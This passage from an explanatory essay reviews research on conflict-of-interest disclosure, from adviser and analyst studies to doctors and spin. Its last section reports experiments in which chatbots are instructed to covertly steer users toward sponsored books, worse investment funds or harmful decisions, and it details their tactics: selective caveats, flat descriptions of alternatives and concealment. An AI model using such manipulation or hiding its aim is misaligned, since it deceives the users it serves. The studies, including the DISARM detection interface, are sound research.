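Wanting a different adviser is reasonable, because this one recommended the better portfolio but the bonus might be on the worse one next time. Choosing Portfolio B because of the disclosure is harder to defend, since a self-interested recommendation of A may be weak evidence for A but isn't evidence against it. Participants could have ignored the advice and compared the prizes. In a separate pilot test with no adviser, 93% of students preferred A, so some participants who read the disclosure apparently chose worse than they would have with no advice. The students may have had different tastes from the working adults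 in the main experiment, but that can't explain the gap between the adults who read the disclosure and those who didn't, because the researchers assigned the disclosure at random.

Sah and Feiler call the loss of trust the "disclosure penalty". They think it arises because people judge the character of an adviser who would get into a conflict of interest in the first place. Consistent with this, the penalty shrank when participants learned that the adviser had no control over the conflict. Disclosure had an opposing effect, the "altruistic signal", when advisers recommended something that would cost them their bonus, because it also showed that they had put the client first. Whether trust rose or fell overall depended on which effect was stronger.

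An agent's proposals would rarely benefit from this signal, because an agent that gains from every approval gives up its reward only when it recommends doing nothing or volunteers facts that make approval less likely.

Whether the adviser was present helps explain why the pressure to comply and the disclosure penalty seem to have opposite effects. In the die-roll experiments where disclosure raised compliance, choosers had to decide in front of their adviser. Sah and Feiler gave the advice in writing, online, to reduce this pressure. People who distrust an adviser may go along with bad advice when refusing is embarrassing and turn down good advice when it isn't. But the quality of the advice also differed between the experiments, so a stronger test would vary both the quality and the adviser's presence in one experiment.

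### When disclosure improves the advice

In the second dot experiment, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers get rid of their conflict of interest, which advisers in the coin and house experiments couldn't do. Advisers could choose to earn $5 if the advisee was accurate, or $10 if the advisee guessed at least 100 too high.

When advisers knew they would have to disclose their choice, 33% took the conflicted payment, compared with 63% of those who wouldn't have to. The average advice was 8 dots too high instead of 62, and 35% of advisees guessed correctly instead of 14%. Most of the advisers who turned down the conflict gave an ethical reason. In the third experiment, letting advisers decide whether to disclose worked about as well as forcing them to. With voluntary disclosure, 23% took the conflicted payment, compared with 16% under mandatory disclosure and 39% without disclosure.

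Disclosure helped here mainly because advisers wanted to have nothing to disclose, and much less because advisees became better at correcting. An agent can't choose what it is rewarded for, because its developer decides that. If the developer had to tell customers that it trains agents on their approvals, it might train them on how the migrations turned out instead.

The adviser's profession may matter too. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could reduce bias in advice when advisers thought the norm in their setting was to put clients first, and increase it when they thought the norm was to put themselves first. On this account, disclosure reminds advisers of the norm they already associate with the job.

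Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, paired investors with financial advisers and let some investors penalize their adviser at a cost to themselves. Investors were better off when advisers disclosed their conflicts and investors could penalize them. In an experiment by Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt, disclosure reduced bias when recipients got feedback and advisers could build a reputation.

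These findings suggest that the 2005 result depended on advisers having nothing to lose. But Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that reputation and disclosure can work against each other. In their experiment, participants acting as investors chose between two jars of coins, Jar A and Jar B, using only an expert's estimates. Experts earned $0.75 for each investor who hired them and another $0.50 if that investor picked Jar A. After each round, investors learned the value of their jar and roughly what the other was worth, then gave the expert one to five stars. Other investors could see the expert's average rating when choosing whom to hire.

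Without disclosure, competition for good ratings was enough to keep experts from favoring Jar A on average. With disclosure, experts valued the same jar about 52 cents higher when it was Jar A than when it was Jar B. Investors did not rate these experts significantly lower, and they were about 12 percentage points more likely to pick Jar A than investors who saw the same estimates without the disclosure.

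That last result is surprising because knowing about the expert's bonus should have made investors more wary of Jar A. Deck and Tracy suggest that investors didn't understand what the conflict implied and may also have wanted to help the expert earn more. If they did want to help, the panhandler effect can occur without a face-to-face meeting.

However, the bias was small, about 3% of a typical jar's value, and only marginally significant in some analyses. Experts also earned most of their money from being hired. Deck and Tracy acknowledge that ratings may not keep experts honest when the bonus for biased advice is larger or when clients are less able to judge the advice.

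### Does the adviser have to look like a liar?

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that the experiments favorable to disclosure make deliberate lying unrealistically easy to recognize. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and many gave figures outside it. When recipients later saw the range, they could tell that the adviser had lied. Disclosure badly damages an adviser's credibility in that situation. In the coin experiment, advisers had only a rough idea of the value, so an inflated suggestion could have been an honest mistake.

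The same objection applies to Church and Kuang's sanctions. Once an investor decided to use them, the system punished bad advice automatically, even if the investor hadn't recognized it as bad. Church and Kuang acknowledge that sanctions would be less of a threat where investors can't tell a biased adviser from an unlucky one. Cain and Banker note that in some designs in Sah's work on norms, the medical advisers knew which option was better, while the financial advisers could plausibly claim not to. The medical setting might therefore have improved the advice because of its norms, or because its advisers couldn't claim ignorance.

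Cain and Banker are right that most real conflicts of interest are less clear-cut than those in the experiments. A doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely think the drug is best, and a patient who gets worse can't tell whether the advice was biased. But their objection doesn't fully explain the 2014 dot experiments, where advisers knew the exact number and advisees knew that they knew it, so wrong advice could hardly be innocent. Disclosure still made the advice worse when advisers couldn't refuse the conflict. Those advisers didn't have to worry about their reputation or punishment. It seems to matter whether someone will find out about the lie and can do something about it, not just whether the adviser is lying.

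The objection is also weaker against the second dot experiment, in which disclosure improved advice without any punishment, because advisers avoided the conflict before giving any advice. It doesn't count against Deck and Tracy, who used coins so that experts could claim to believe their estimates. They found that ratings removed the bias when there was no disclosure.

### Inflated numbers and flattering words

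These experiments provide limited evidence about framing because nearly all the advisers gave a number or recommended an option, and none of the experiments varied whether the adviser described the same facts in flattering or unflattering words.

An inflated number is fairly easy to correct if you know how much advisers usually add. An estimator in the coin experiment who knew that advisers with a disclosed conflict add about $7 could have subtracted $7 from a suggested $24. She could have done this without understanding her own psychology or knowing which advisers were dishonest.

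The manager can't do this with "97% of records transfer cleanly." The figure is true, so lowering it would make it less accurate. She can work out the failure rate from it, but she can't tell from the proposal how much the wording has changed her impression or what it leaves out.

The same difference affects advisers. Disclosure led them to give higher numbers, but an agent that already writes "97%" in every proposal can't make that wording much more flattering. If it learned to compensate for a manager's suspicion, it would more likely add favorable facts and leave out unfavorable ones, which the manager would have more trouble noticing than an implausibly high number.

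Reputation and punishment also work less well against framing. They improved advice in experiments where recipients could at least roughly compare the adviser's number with the truth. If the manager later finds that 300 records failed, the agent's statement was still accurate, so she has no obvious reason to give the agent a bad rating. A company that punished false statements would also have no grounds to punish this one. Cain and Banker's point about plausible excuses therefore applies even more to framing than to inflated advice.

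The findings on pressure and the disclosure penalty may carry over better, because neither depends on a numerical estimate. The manager could approve a migration to avoid seeming to accuse the developer of something, or turn down a good one because she dislikes how the developer trained the agent.

A second opinion could help with framing as well as with inflated advice. A colleague with no stake in the migration would have to look at the same records and say which facts she would have put first. She wouldn't have to supply a better number, since the agent's number was correct.

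## Physicians, investors and film audiences facing interested sources

Most participants in the adviser experiments had a few dollars at stake and had never done the task before. Professionals who hear from interested sources every week might be better at correcting for framing, because they have had practice and bear the consequences of their mistakes.

### Investors who read "hold" as "sell"

Stock analysts at brokerage firms publish recommendations, usually on a five-step scale of strong buy, buy, hold, sell and strong sell. They have reasons to rate stocks generously. A "buy" can lead any investor to trade and pay the firm a commission, while a "sell" mostly matters to people who already own the stock. Company managers may also stop talking to analysts who criticize them. The incentive is stronger for "affiliated" analysts, whose bank also earns fees as an underwriter, selling the company's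 new shares to investors.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, tested whether investors allow for analysts' incentives. An earlier version, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004), reports that fewer than 5% of about 121,000 recommendations were "sell" or "strong sell". On a scale from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy), unaffiliated analysts averaged 3.76 and affiliated analysts about 4 or more. A "hold", which scores 3, was therefore a poor rating, and investors could read it as one, much as receivers in the promise experiment learned to read a competitive promise of $6 as $5.

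The researchers treated trades under $20,000 as coming from individuals and trades over $50,000 as coming from institutions. They counted how many trades buyers and sellers initiated on the day of a recommendation and the next trading day, then compared the balance with what was normal for that stock and group of traders. The table shows the reactions to recommendations from unaffiliated analysts from 1994 to mid-2001.

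| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Small traders took the words literally, while large traders read "buy" as "hold" and "hold" as "sell".

The best evidence of discounting is that large traders bought after a "strong buy" from an unaffiliated analyst but not after the same recommendation from an affiliated one, whose interests were different. Small traders bought just as readily in both cases.

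Large traders don't seem to have been overly suspicious. Malmendier and Shanthikumar calculated that an investor who took affiliated analysts literally would have ended up 17.8% behind the market after a year, compared with 4.5% for unaffiliated analysts. Some of that gap arose because companies that had recently issued shares generally did badly. But even an investor who bought only the "strong buys" and sold everything else would have trailed the market, by 3.9% with affiliated analysts and 2.5% with unaffiliated ones.

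Small traders may not have known which analysts were affiliated, since finding out takes work. That doesn't explain why they took unaffiliated analysts' recommendations literally, when almost no analyst ever said "sell". They could also have turned to the 105 brokerage firms, out of 382, that did no underwriting during the period. These firms gave the least inflated recommendations, but small traders responded slightly less to their "buys" than to those of other firms.

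Small traders may also just buy whatever is in the news. Mikhail, Walther and Willis (2007) found that small traders were net buyers after analysts changed a recommendation, even after downgrades. This makes trust in analysts a less complete explanation of their trades. Buying on news can't fully explain them either, because small traders in the other study sold more than usual after a "sell" recommendation.

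Large traders had several advantages that the study can't separate. Institutions employ specialists, who get frequent feedback and may lose clients if they follow bad advice, and people with a talent for finance are more likely to take such jobs. The study also doesn't show that large traders thought about analysts' motives, since a trader could learn from experience that stocks tend to do badly after a "hold".

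Small traders changed how they responded to analysts' recommendations after a series of scandals. Press coverage of analysts' conflicts of interest increased sharply in August 2001, and in May 2002 the investment bank Merrill Lynch reached an initial settlement with the state of New York. A Merrill Lynch analyst had privately called stocks "crap" while recommending them in public. From then on, small traders sold after a "hold" and bought after a "buy" from firms that did no underwriting. The falling stock market might explain the selling, but it doesn't explain the new interest in those firms. The conflict of interest had been public knowledge for years, so small traders seem to have needed a vivid example before they acted on it.

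### Films that critics couldn't see

Film audiences have plenty of practice but little at stake. Studios usually show films to critics before release. When they don't, the film has a "cold opening". According to the unraveling argument, audiences should take the missing reviews as a bad sign.

*Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) covers the 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American theaters between 2000 and 2009. Studios released 163 of them without showing them to critics first. The paper's averages imply that critics eventually ranked these films at about the 21st percentile and the others at about the 53rd. A moviegoer who saw no reviews should therefore have expected a bad film, though not the worst of the year.

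Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, compared the revenues of reviewed films and cold-opened films, which studios withhold from critics before release. After adjusting for quality ratings, budget, advertising, genre and other differences, they estimated that cold-opened films earned 10–30% more domestic revenue. A cold opening should have made no difference to revenue if audiences judged unreviewed films correctly on average. Fans also rated cold-opened films lower than the critics' scores would predict, as if they had expected something better.

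Brown and colleagues warn that the link may not be causal. Studios choose which films to open cold, and may pick those whose audiences don't read critics anyway. Horror and suspense films, for example, were much more common among the cold openings. Adjusting for genre helps but can't account for everything a studio knows about its audience.

An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, which covered 856 films, found that cold-opened films, which critics don't see before release, had higher revenue in American theaters but not in foreign markets or DVD sales. This is some evidence against the idea that these films simply had fans who ignored critics, since those fans should have bought the DVDs too. DVD sales may not have been higher because anyone could read the reviews or ask a friend by the time a DVD came out.

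Even if the effect is causal, most moviegoers may have understood what the lack of reviews meant, since a minority who didn't could account for the extra revenue. Others may never have noticed that there were no reviews. A notice at the box office saying "not shown to critics" would help them, but not people who noticed and thought it meant nothing.

Experience seems to have helped studios more than it helped audiences. Among the films for which Brown and colleagues had full data, the share that opened cold rose from about 6% in 2000–2005 to about 18% in 2006–2009. The extra revenue from opening cold didn't shrink as more films did it. It was clear only in the later period, though the earlier period had just 43 cold openings, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

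### Doctors who see a funding label

Doctors are trained to judge evidence, and drug companies pay for much of the evidence they read. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (Leuz, Malani and colleagues, 2023) cites figures for 2014 in which the industry funded 6,550 human trials and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, funded 1,048.

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, tested how American internists respond to funding disclosures. The doctors read abstracts describing trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was, for example in its sample size and use of blinding. They also varied the funding disclosure, with some abstracts naming a drug company and others the NIH.

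According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors had more confidence in more rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. But if a drug company had paid for a trial, they thought it less rigorous, trusted it less and were less willing to prescribe the drug. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors marked down company-funded studies by similar amounts whether the studies were high or low quality.

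This looks like over-discounting, because randomization and blinding protect a trial from many kinds of bias whoever pays for it. But they don't stop a company from shelving an unfavorable trial or reporting only the outcomes that went well, and an abstract wouldn't reveal either, so some discount is reasonable even for an excellent trial. An equal discount would be right only if these hidden problems did as much damage to rigorous trials as to weak ones, which nobody can check here because the drugs were hypothetical. The lower ratings for rigor are harder to defend, since doctors could read about the methods for themselves.

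The doctors also had an unusual reason to look at the label. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the 269 participants knew that the study was about funding disclosure. In two later experiments the participants didn't know this, and the label had no detectable effect.

*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) reports the first study, in which 354 French general practitioners each read one abstract from a real industry-funded trial with a favorable conclusion. A third of the doctors saw no funding information, a third saw the company's name, and the rest saw both the name and the authors' financial ties to the industry. Compared with doctors who saw no funding information, average confidence in the conclusion on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.2 points higher among those who saw only the name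 and 0.4 points lower among those who saw the name and the ties. Neither difference was statistically significant. The study was large enough to rule out a big effect of the company's name alone, but full disclosure could still have lowered confidence by as much as 1.3 points.

In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to judge one abstract about an invented antipsychotic. They rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when it disclosed industry funding and 4.76 when it didn't. Yet they knew about the problem in general. When asked afterwards whether a drug company can influence study results, they rated their agreement at 8.0 out of 10 on average.

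The psychiatrists did discount good news. They rated the abstract's credibility at 4.29 if the new drug beat the existing one and 5.10 if it didn't. They may have assumed that a company sponsored any trial of a new antipsychotic, in which case they learned nothing new from the label. The same could be true of the French doctors.

The doctors in Kesselheim and colleagues' study also read three abstracts each, so they could compare funding labels, while the French and Dutch doctors read only one. Comparison may have drawn attention to the funder, as it seems to have drawn attention to the speaker's freedom of choice in Ghasemi and colleagues' experiments. The studies differed in many other ways, including country and specialty, so it isn't certain that knowing the study's aim explains their different results.

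### Doctors who read spin

Doctors can at least see from a funding label whose interest to consider, but they get no such cue from spin, which in medical research means reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. Spin is mostly a kind of emphasis framing. For example, if a trial mainly tests whether a cancer drug extends survival and finds that it doesn't, the abstract might focus on a subgroup of patients who did better.

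Spin is common, but researchers have rarely tested how it affects readers. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 heart trials whose main result was not statistically significant and found spin in 57% of the abstracts. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 reports on spin, found only two that had tested its effect on readers.

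One of the two was the SPIIN trial, which Boutron and colleagues (2014) describe in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*. The researchers chose published cancer trials whose main result was not significant but whose abstract ended with a favorable spin, and rewrote each abstract without the spin. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, 300 clinicians took part, 150 for each version. They were recruited from people who run, write about or review trials.

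Clinicians who read the original wording rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval is 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be tiny or fairly large. Their interest in reading the full article was also 0.77 points higher, but they rated the trial's rigor 0.59 points lower.

The lower rating for rigor suggests that some clinicians sensed a problem with the abstract. But as a group they still rated the treatment more highly, much as Keren's shoppers trusted one butcher and bought from the other. The plainer version may also have made the trial seem more careful because its authors admitted that the drug hadn't worked. We can't tell from the averages whether the clinicians who doubted the trial were the same ones who overrated the drug.

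The SPIIN trial measured the framing effect that remained after any discounting by the experts. It could not measure how much they discounted, because that would have required a comparison with readers who trusted the authors completely. The nearest comparison is *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019), in which patients and caregivers read news stories about drug studies. Spin raised their ratings of the treatment by 1.7 to 2.3 points, two to three times as much as in the SPIIN trial. Expertise may have protected the clinicians, but the news stories may also have contained heavier spin than the abstracts.

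The doctors in Kesselheim and colleagues' study could respond to the funding label as soon as they read it, because they already knew what drug companies want. To correct for spin, a doctor has to find the trial's main question, check the result and notice that the conclusion is about something else. That takes time, and nothing in the abstract prompts her to do it. She may not suspect an academic author, although academics also benefit when their results look exciting. A doctor who relies on labels could reject a sound trial because a company paid for it, then believe a spun abstract from a university. The manager could likewise mark down every proposal labeled "written by an AI agent" and still miss what one of them leaves out.

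None of these experiments varied both the funding label and the spin, so we can't tell from them whether the label would make doctors look for spin or just make them think worse of every abstract.

### When everyone can look up the tie

Leuz and colleagues looked outside experiments for signs that doctors and researchers discount articles that disclose conflicts of interest. They examined citations of more than 17,000 articles that seven medical journals published between 1988 and 2008. Articles that disclosed a conflict had over two and a half times as many citations as articles that disclosed none. The gap may not mean that readers trust such articles more, because drug companies tend to fund strong researchers, whose work would attract attention anyway.

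To get around this, Leuz and colleagues used a change in disclosure rules. Many journals tightened their policies around 2001 and 2002, so some authors disclosed a conflict of interest for the first time. The study tracked citations to an article that each of these authors had published earlier, with no disclosure. The article's quality couldn't have changed, but after the author's new disclosure its citations fell by up to 7%, compared with those of a similar author who disclosed nothing.

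The drop was larger for review articles, which leave more room for an author's opinion, and for less well-known authors. Both patterns make sense if readers rely more on an author's interests when they have less other information. But people cite articles for many reasons, and an author who starts working with industry may also change topics or stop promoting old work. Even if the drop reflects discounting, nobody knows whether 7% is too much or too little, because some of the earlier articles may have had an undisclosed conflict, while others may have been written years before the author took any industry money.

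Experts who had to choose among good articles also seemed to discount research from interested sources. A University of Chicago program recommends research to family physicians from a list that experts have already screened for quality. Articles on the list were less likely to be recommended if they disclosed a conflict of interest. Journal referees may behave differently. Leuz and colleagues cite a 2019 emergency medicine study in which disclosures had no effect on referees.

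Companies try to persuade the doctors they pay, and those doctors in turn advise patients. Since 2013, American law has required companies to publish their payments to doctors on a public website. A 2023 study in *The BMJ* linked such payments to the use of cancer drugs that guidelines don't recommend or that offer little value (summarized in BMJ Group, 2023). In a 2026 Yale study of a rare lung disease, pulmonary arterial hypertension, doctors who had received payments connected with a drug were more likely to prescribe it. According to PH-KSP's *Do financial conflicts of interest influence medical prescribing practices?* (2026), prescribing rose with the number of payments, and these doctors used fewer generic alternatives.

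Publishing the payments hasn't eliminated the link between payments and prescribing. The payments may not have caused the prescriptions, since companies may seek out doctors who already like their drugs. The link might also have been stronger without publication. Some doctors may have turned down payments to avoid appearing on the website, like the advisers who gave up a conflicted payment in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments. A study that includes only doctors who still accept money would miss those who turned it down.

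## Experiments with AI systems that have a commercial or hidden aim

Researchers can randomly assign a commercial aim to chatbots, which they can't do with doctors' payments from drug companies. With full transcripts, they can study how the chatbot steers people as well as whether it succeeds.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 and told them they would receive it. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored".

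Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading AI models and also put sponsored books first. The chatbot described every book neutrally to one group and was instructed to persuade the other three to choose a sponsored book. Of these three groups, one got no warning, and another was warned in advance and saw "Sponsored" labels on the promoted books. For the third, the chatbot was also instructed to hide what it was doing.

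Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take $1. The researchers asked them whether they had noticed any bias or steering and, if so, which books the system had favored. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Finally, the researchers revealed the sponsorship and let people choose again between the book and the dollar.

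| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot persuades, no warning | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot persuades, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot persuades and conceals it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

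Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference by itself to the share of people who chose a sponsored book. That share more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them.

That share was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The standard errors that Salvi and colleagues report give a 95% confidence interval from about 12.5 points lower to 1 point higher. The labels may have helped somewhat, but even if they lowered the share by 12.5 points, nearly half of the participants would still have chosen a sponsored book. This comparison is a little less reliable than the others because the group without labels took part in January and the group with labels in February.

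Most people who failed to identify the steering did not notice any bias. When the chatbot persuaded people without warning, only 22.3% of them reported any bias, but those who did named the right books 80.1% of the time. That 22.3% may include people who would suspect any shop if a researcher asked. The scores for the search page imply that about 12% of its users reported bias, and they were barely better than chance at saying which books it had favored.

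Detection accuracy was surprisingly low, at 35.1%, when the labels were on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't apply them to what the chatbot was telling them. Some may also have thought that promotion the researchers had announced didn't count as bias, in which case the score understates what they noticed.

### Did they choose badly?

People who followed the chatbot's recommendation did not necessarily make a mistake. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so on average these books suited the reader as well as the others the chatbot found. Someone who would have enjoyed any of them lost nothing by taking the one the chatbot praised.

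But random sponsorship also means that the chatbot's extra enthusiasm was unrelated to which book was best. If participants had ignored it completely, they should have chosen sponsored books about as often as people who read neutral descriptions, who chose them 26.8% of the time. When sponsored books were labelled, participants chose them 55.5% of the time. As a group they discounted the chatbot's praise far too little, even if the mistake did most of them very little harm.

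The choice between the book and the dollar supports this reading. The share of people who kept their book at first ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across the groups, and the differences were not significant. People seem to have liked the books the chatbot persuaded them to choose about as much as others liked theirs.

After the reveal, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. Only about a third had kept it before the reveal, so the number keeping it fell by roughly a seventh. Some people may have been annoyed, while others may have sensibly lowered their opinion of a book whose praise had proved worthless. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels. It should have been smaller if the labels had already led them to discount the praise.

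### What the chatbots said about the other books

Salvi and colleagues classified the chatbot's tactics in 1,207 conversations where it was trying to persuade. It rarely lied outright. When it had no instruction to hide its aim, its descriptions of sponsored books contained demonstrably false praise only 3 percentage points more often than its descriptions of other books, but used superlatives and emotional language 96 points more often.

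The chatbot also undersold the unsponsored books, mostly through emphasis framing. It attached caveats or warnings to them far more often than to sponsored books (a gap of 55 points), and it often described them flatly, giving no reason to be interested. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

These omissions and caveats may have mattered more than the praise. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot hedged about the alternatives or described them flatly. Fitting the sponsored book to the reader's tastes also predicted that choice, but superlatives did not, perhaps because nearly every conversation contained them. However, the chatbot chose its own tactics as each conversation developed. It may have hedged more with readers who were already easy to persuade, so the study can't show that hedging caused their choices.

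If hedging does work, a "Sponsored" label draws attention to the wrong book. A wary reader will discount praise for the labelled book, but she has no obvious reason to distrust a remark that an unlabelled book "starts slowly". The manager in the migration example could have the same problem if an agent offers her two schedules and lists the risks of only one.

The labels hardly changed how the chatbot wrote, except that it occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Blog readers in research by Sah and her colleagues made a similar inference on their own when they took a disclosure as a sign of expertise.

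Concealment worked partly because the chatbot toned down these tactics. It described the alternatives more fully and did less to match the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. This made it about 20 points less persuasive, but it was still much more persuasive than the chatbot that described every book neutrally, and fewer than 15% of people reported any bias.

### When following the chatbot costs money

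Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice with a right answer, whereas a shopper may reasonably not care which of several good novels she gets. Participants decided how much to invest in an index fund in each period, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index but charged different fees. One provider charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller percentage at the end.

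If an investor pays in x each period, the final value of the fund is proportional to

(x − β) × (1 − α)

Here β is the fee for each purchase and α is the share that the provider takes at the end. The market multiplies both funds by the same factor, so its performance doesn't affect which provider is better.

Suppose Provider A charges $1 per purchase and 4% of the balance at the end, while Provider B charges $4 and 1%. Someone who invests $50 per period keeps $47.04 of each payment with A and $45.54 with B, before any market gains or losses. Someone who invests $200 keeps $191.04 with A and $194.04 with B. The two are equal at $100. For any other amount one provider is worse, though an investor may think the choice between the two kinds of fee is a matter of taste.

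The chatbot promoted a randomly chosen provider. Some investors saw a chatbot with no apparent owner. Others saw one that their bank provided, with a disclosure that the bank had a financial interest in their decision. Another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor chose the promoted provider.

The chatbot with no apparent owner raised the share of investors choosing the better provider by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that provider, compared with no advice, and lowered the share choosing the better provider by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Telling investors about the bank and its interest did not significantly change either result.

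By the shrinkage yardstick, these investors made no detectable correction for the bank's interest. They also did badly by the accuracy yardstick when the chatbot promoted the worse provider, since choosing it was a mistake for anyone who preferred more money to less. An investor who realized that the bank might profit from either provider should have ignored its bare recommendation and compared the fees herself. But the calculation was hard enough that many people got it wrong without advice, and the chatbot offered a convincing answer.

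The result also makes low stakes a less likely explanation for the weak effect of the book labels, because people failed to discount a chatbot's advice even when following it could cost them money. The disclosure gave them a reason to be careful, but they didn't know which fund was worse, so they couldn't tell from it that they were about to lose money.

### Pointing out manipulation as it happens

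Some hidden aims are not commercial. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Sahand Sabour and colleagues, which found that chatbots with hidden objectives could steer people toward harmful financial and emotional decisions. The chatbots did this even when they weren't told which manipulative tactics to use.

Smith and colleagues built an interface called DISARM to protect people during such conversations. They tested it on 488 Americans who wanted advice from an AI. Each participant chose a topic from several that they felt unsure about, then exchanged seven to ten messages with a chatbot instructed to steer them toward something harmful without revealing this aim. If someone asked about managing money, for example, the chatbot might push them toward high-risk decisions.

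For 238 of the participants, DISARM stepped in after the chatbot's third reply:

1. A notice appeared in the middle of the screen, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure in its latest reply.
2. A short tutorial explained how to use the interface.
3. From then on, a small tag marked every reply that used a manipulative tactic.
4. Anyone who clicked on a reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be working on them and the hidden aim it might serve.
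5. A summary showed how much of the whole conversation had been manipulative and what a healthier assistant would have done.

Participants rated how true a statement about their topic was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Without DISARM, their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points in the direction the chatbot was pushing. With it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Adjusted for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

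DISARM also reduced trust in the chatbot's good intentions, which averaged 5.02 on a seven-point scale without the interface and 3.51 with it. Yet only 4.6% of messages from people who saw the disclosures challenged the chatbot's motives, and 40.5% contained no resistance of any kind. Much of the correction must have happened without any open accusation, so someone who read only the transcripts could easily have missed it.

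The experiment made disclosure unusually easy because the chatbot wrote down, before each reply, which tactic it would use and what aim the tactic would serve, and DISARM only had to display that plan. A real company might not provide such a plan, and a manipulative system might write a false one. Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but their AI classifier hardly agreed with two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. A version of DISARM that relied on such a classifier would miss real manipulation and flag innocent sentences.

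The study also can't show whether the disclosures made people discount the chatbot's claims too much. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so becoming less persuadable was always an improvement. A stronger test would include an honest chatbot that argued for something true, with the same interface and perhaps a few mistaken tags. If people then rejected the true claim too, DISARM would have made them more suspicious but not more accurate.

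### Why one disclosure worked much better

These three experiments differed in what was disclosed to people and in what the researchers measured afterwards. For the books, the last row of the table shows the chatbot's influence as the increase over the group that read neutral descriptions.

| | Labels on books | Bank's disclosure | DISARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people learned | That the chatbot would promote some books, and which ones | That the bank had a financial interest in their choice | Which phrases were manipulative, how they worked and what aim they might serve |
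| Harm it revealed | None | A possible conflict, but not which fund was worse | An aim that could hurt them |
| Outcome measured | Choice of book | Choice of fund | Stated belief |
| Change in the chatbot's influence | About one-sixth smaller, possibly by chance | No detectable change | 78% smaller |

DISARM was much more specific than a "Sponsored" label, which left readers to work out how the chatbot's sentences were affecting them. DISARM highlighted the sentences and explained their likely effect, which gave readers some idea of what to correct for. This fits the sponsorship meta-analysis, in which disclosures helped people understand persuasive intent more when they mentioned it.

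It also gave them a stronger reason to resist. Someone may still want to read a novel after learning that a shop is promoting it, but learning that a chatbot is manipulating her into reckless investments gives her good reason to stop listening, even if she doesn't follow the explanation of its tactics.

Beliefs may also be easier to protect than choices. DISARM lowered people's trust in the chatbot's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. Nobody had to make a real decision at the end, so the 78% figure may overstate how much DISARM would change what people do.

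The participants in the DISARM study had also rated the statement before the conversation, so they already had an opinion they could keep. People who distrusted the bookselling chatbot still had to choose a book, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up online. They were more like Sah and Loewenstein's advisees, who had seen only nine dots and so followed advice they distrusted.

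DISARM interrupted the conversation and made people go through a tutorial, whereas a shopper can easily ignore a label. The tutorial might also become easier to ignore if people saw the same warning every day.

The most likely reasons for the gap seem to be how specific the warning was and the harm it revealed, but DISARM combined the two. Researchers could separate them by giving the manipulative chatbot only a plain label, such as "this assistant has its own agenda", and by highlighting and explaining phrases in the bookselling chatbot's messages. If the plain label worked nearly as well as DISARM, knowing that the chatbot had a harmful aim would matter more than the details. If people chose far fewer sponsored books when phrases were highlighted and explained, specific explanations would be useful even when little is at stake.

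### Do people suspect an AI less than a person?

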